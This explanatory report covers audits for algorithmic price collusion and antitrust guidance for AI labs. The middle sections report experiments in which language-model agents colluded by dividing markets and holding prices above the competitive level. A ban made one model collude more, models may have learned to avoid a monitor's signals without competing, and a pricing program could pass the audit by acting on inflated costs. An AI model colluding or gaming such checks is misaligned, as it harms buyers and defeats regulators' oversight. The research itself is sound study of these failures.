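Hartline, Long and Zhang propose to audit what a pricing program did instead of how it works. Their test measures regret, which is the extra profit a seller would have made at different prices if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. Suppose a hotel charges $120 every night and fills 40 rooms that cost $20 each to service, so it earns $4,000. At $110 it would have filled 50 rooms and earned $4,500, so its regret is $500 a night. A competing hotel would discover this and lower its rate, and its average regret would shrink towards zero, while a cartel member would keep charging $120 and its regret would stay at $500.

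The audit uses a strict measure called calibrated regret. For each price the seller charged, the auditor asks whether a different price would have earned more on the same occasions. A colluding seller can pass a simpler test that compares its profit only with what the best single price would have earned.

Hartline and colleagues give an example, scaled here to dollars. Two sellers face buyers who value each product at anything from $0 to $100. The first seller has a cost of $10 and can recognise buyers who value neither product above $50. It charges them $30 and everyone else $66, which is also its rival's price, and earns about $1,780 from every 100 buyers. No single price would have earned more than about $1,773, so the seller has no regret by the simpler measure. But it would have earned about $1,911 if it had charged $60 every time it charged $66, so it does have regret by the calibrated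 measure.

For each period, the auditor needs the probability the program gave to each possible price, the price it charged, and the quantity it sold. The auditor doesn't need rivals' prices, source code or the seller's exact cost. However, the auditor has to estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices, so the program must sometimes choose prices at random. If it charges $110 on 5% of nights, the auditor counts each sale on those nights 20 times, which gives the right estimate on average. The seller could report false probabilities, but Hartline and colleagues expect cryptography to let the seller prove that it drew its prices from the reported probabilities.

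The audit may need an enormous amount of data. Let k be the number of possible prices, P the highest of them, π the smallest probability the program gives to any price, ε the margin of error and 1 − α the level of confidence. The number of periods that guarantees an accurate result is

2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/ε)² × (1/π + 1)².

With five prices, a probability of at least 2% for each, a margin of error of 10% of the highest price and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 90 million periods, or 171 years at one price a minute. The formula covers the worst case, so a real audit might need far fewer periods, and a website that sets a new price for each visitor could collect data much faster. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) also removes the requirement that the program give every price some chance of being chosen.

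### What the audit can and cannot clear

The audit can clear sellers whose prices rise together for a good reason. If every hotel in a business district charges more on weekdays, when demand is higher, each can be charging its most profitable rate and so have no regret. A seller can also pass regardless of what its rivals do. But a program that experiments too little can't pass even if it competes, and a badly designed program may have high regret without colluding. Hartline and colleagues defend the strict standard by pointing out that firms can easily obtain programs that meet it.

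Some sellers with high prices would pass the audit. The auditor doesn't know the seller's cost, so it considers a range of possible costs and uses the one most favourable to the seller. If the hotel's cost were $70 a room instead of $20, it would earn as much at $120 as at $110. An auditor who can't rule out a cost of $70 has to clear the hotel. The 2025 follow-up confirms that programs can pass by acting as if costs were higher than they are. A hub could tell all its clients to enter the same inflated cost. For platforms whose sellers enter their costs into a pricing program, Hartline and colleagues suggest requiring prices that are competitive for those costs, as a partial remedy. Someone would then have to check the costs against the sellers' accounts.

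Another gap appears when only one of two rivals has low regret. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), if one seller uses a program that guarantees low calibrated regret, its competitor has a strong incentive to choose a program that leads both to high prices. The competitor's program can do this by picking prices at random with fixed probabilities, without threatening punishment. An audit of the first seller alone would clear it. Auditing both would probably catch the competitor, since a price that leads a rival to raise its own is usually not the most profitable one when it is set.

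The audit's main strength against a hub is that it works even when the hub withholds information. In an earlier example, a hub recommended $70 to two cement sellers every week without telling them whether demand was high or low. A firewall would have changed nothing. But each seller could have nearly doubled its profit in any week by charging $69, so the audit would find a large regret.

### Penalties, rivals and training for language models

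In a January 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, language models ran competing firms. The models colluded about as much with a written ban as without one, but much less under a public rulebook with penalties. A simple program with fixed thresholds checked for signs that the firms had divided the market, such as each specialising in one product. A firm first got a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and could lose its place in the market for several rounds. It could earn credits against its fines by competing again.

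Collusion scores, from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), averaged 3.10 without rules, 3.02 with a written ban and 1.82 with the enforced rulebook. The ban seems to have backfired with GPT-5 Mini, whose average rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Penalties should deter collusion if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is at least as large as the gain. If dividing the market earns a firm an extra $300 a round and the monitor catches half of all cases, the penalty has to be at least $600. The threat alone was seldom enough, and the monitor took action in 81 of the 90 runs with the rulebook, imposing 427 fines.

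These results probably overstate how much competition returned. The monitor looked for concentration and specialisation, and the researchers scored collusion by the same two signs, so the models may have learned to avoid them without competing much harder. The firms' total profit fell by 16%, but fines account for part of that drop.

Garra measured prices directly. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 competed in Fish and colleagues' simulated market, where the competitive price is $1.47. The table gives the results for the profit prompt, with seven runs of 300 periods for each safeguard.

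| Safeguard | Average price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 7 of 7 |
| A warning in the prompt that someone is monitoring the market | $1.58 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages deducted from profit | $1.51 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller with random prices | $1.33 | 0 of 7 |

The damages grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. The models were given only their reduced profits, not the scheme itself, so they learned that high prices earned less profit. A real regulator would find this hard to copy because it would have to know the competitive price, which Garra could calculate exactly.

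The third seller chose prices at random around $1.47. Adding it lowered the competitive price to about $1.38, and the models priced below that. This suggests that a seller that doesn't use the hub can weaken the hub's influence on a market. But an extra competitor lowers prices in most markets, with or without collusion, and a regulator can't easily create one.

Developers might also train models to compete. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on answers to simple economic games. The self-interested version learned to maximise its own payoff, while the moral version also learned to give weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it did. When the prompt encouraged high prices, the original GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price, the self-interested version charged less, and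 the moral version charged the least, though still more than the competitive price. When the prompt encouraged competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged well below it.

The moral version's low prices are surprising, because a seller that chose the best price for itself, assuming its rival would charge the same, would choose the monopoly price. The training may have worked for some other reason, so it is hard to predict whether it would work in a different market. Businesses would also have little reason to choose a model that charges less than the most profitable price.

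Reading an agent's stated reasoning has not been enough either. Lee and Park found that some models describe their reasoning accurately and still keep prices high.

### Asking the authorities first

Competitors that want to share an intermediary can also seek official reassurance. The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity is the closest model for AI labs. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement concerned technical details, such as the signature of an attack or a way to defend against it, not prices, output, costs, customers or business plans. In 2015 Congress went further and exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from the antitrust laws.

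The 2014 statement built on a business review letter that the Justice Department sent in 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute, whose members wanted to warn one another about cyber threats. To get such a letter, a company describes a planned arrangement, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Such reviews suit a shared intermediary because the applicants can specify who sees which data, how old the data are and who receives the results.

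A letter covers only the conduct the applicants described, and the department can change its position. Like other agency guidance, it does not prevent private lawsuits. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey, several experts recommended this route for AI safety. One asked for "prompt (!)" replies, and another doubted that today's agencies would handle the task well.

General guidelines would help more companies than individual letters would. According to Pillsbury, the agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors included safety zones to make enforcement more predictable. The main zone covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market, but it excluded agreements that are illegal per se. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to Mondaq's *DOJ, FTC Seek Public Comment On Restoring Guidelines Governing Competitor Collaborations*,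 one reason was that the guidelines did not deal with AI, algorithmic pricing or data sharing.

In February 2026, the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain. The FTC listed algorithmic pricing and information sharing as possible subjects, and comments were due by April 24 (DLA Piper, 2026). According to aicentral, the International Center for Law & Economics proposed a safety zone for joint research by firms with up to 25% of a market. Aicentral also reported in July that the agencies had not issued replacement guidelines. There was still no sign of any in mid-November, when most of the Chamber's experts were asking for guidance.

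Labs that set up a joint research venture have some protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must judge such a venture under the rule of reason, and if its members have notified the agencies, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss instead of three times that amount. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls this protection partial for labs that want to slow down together.
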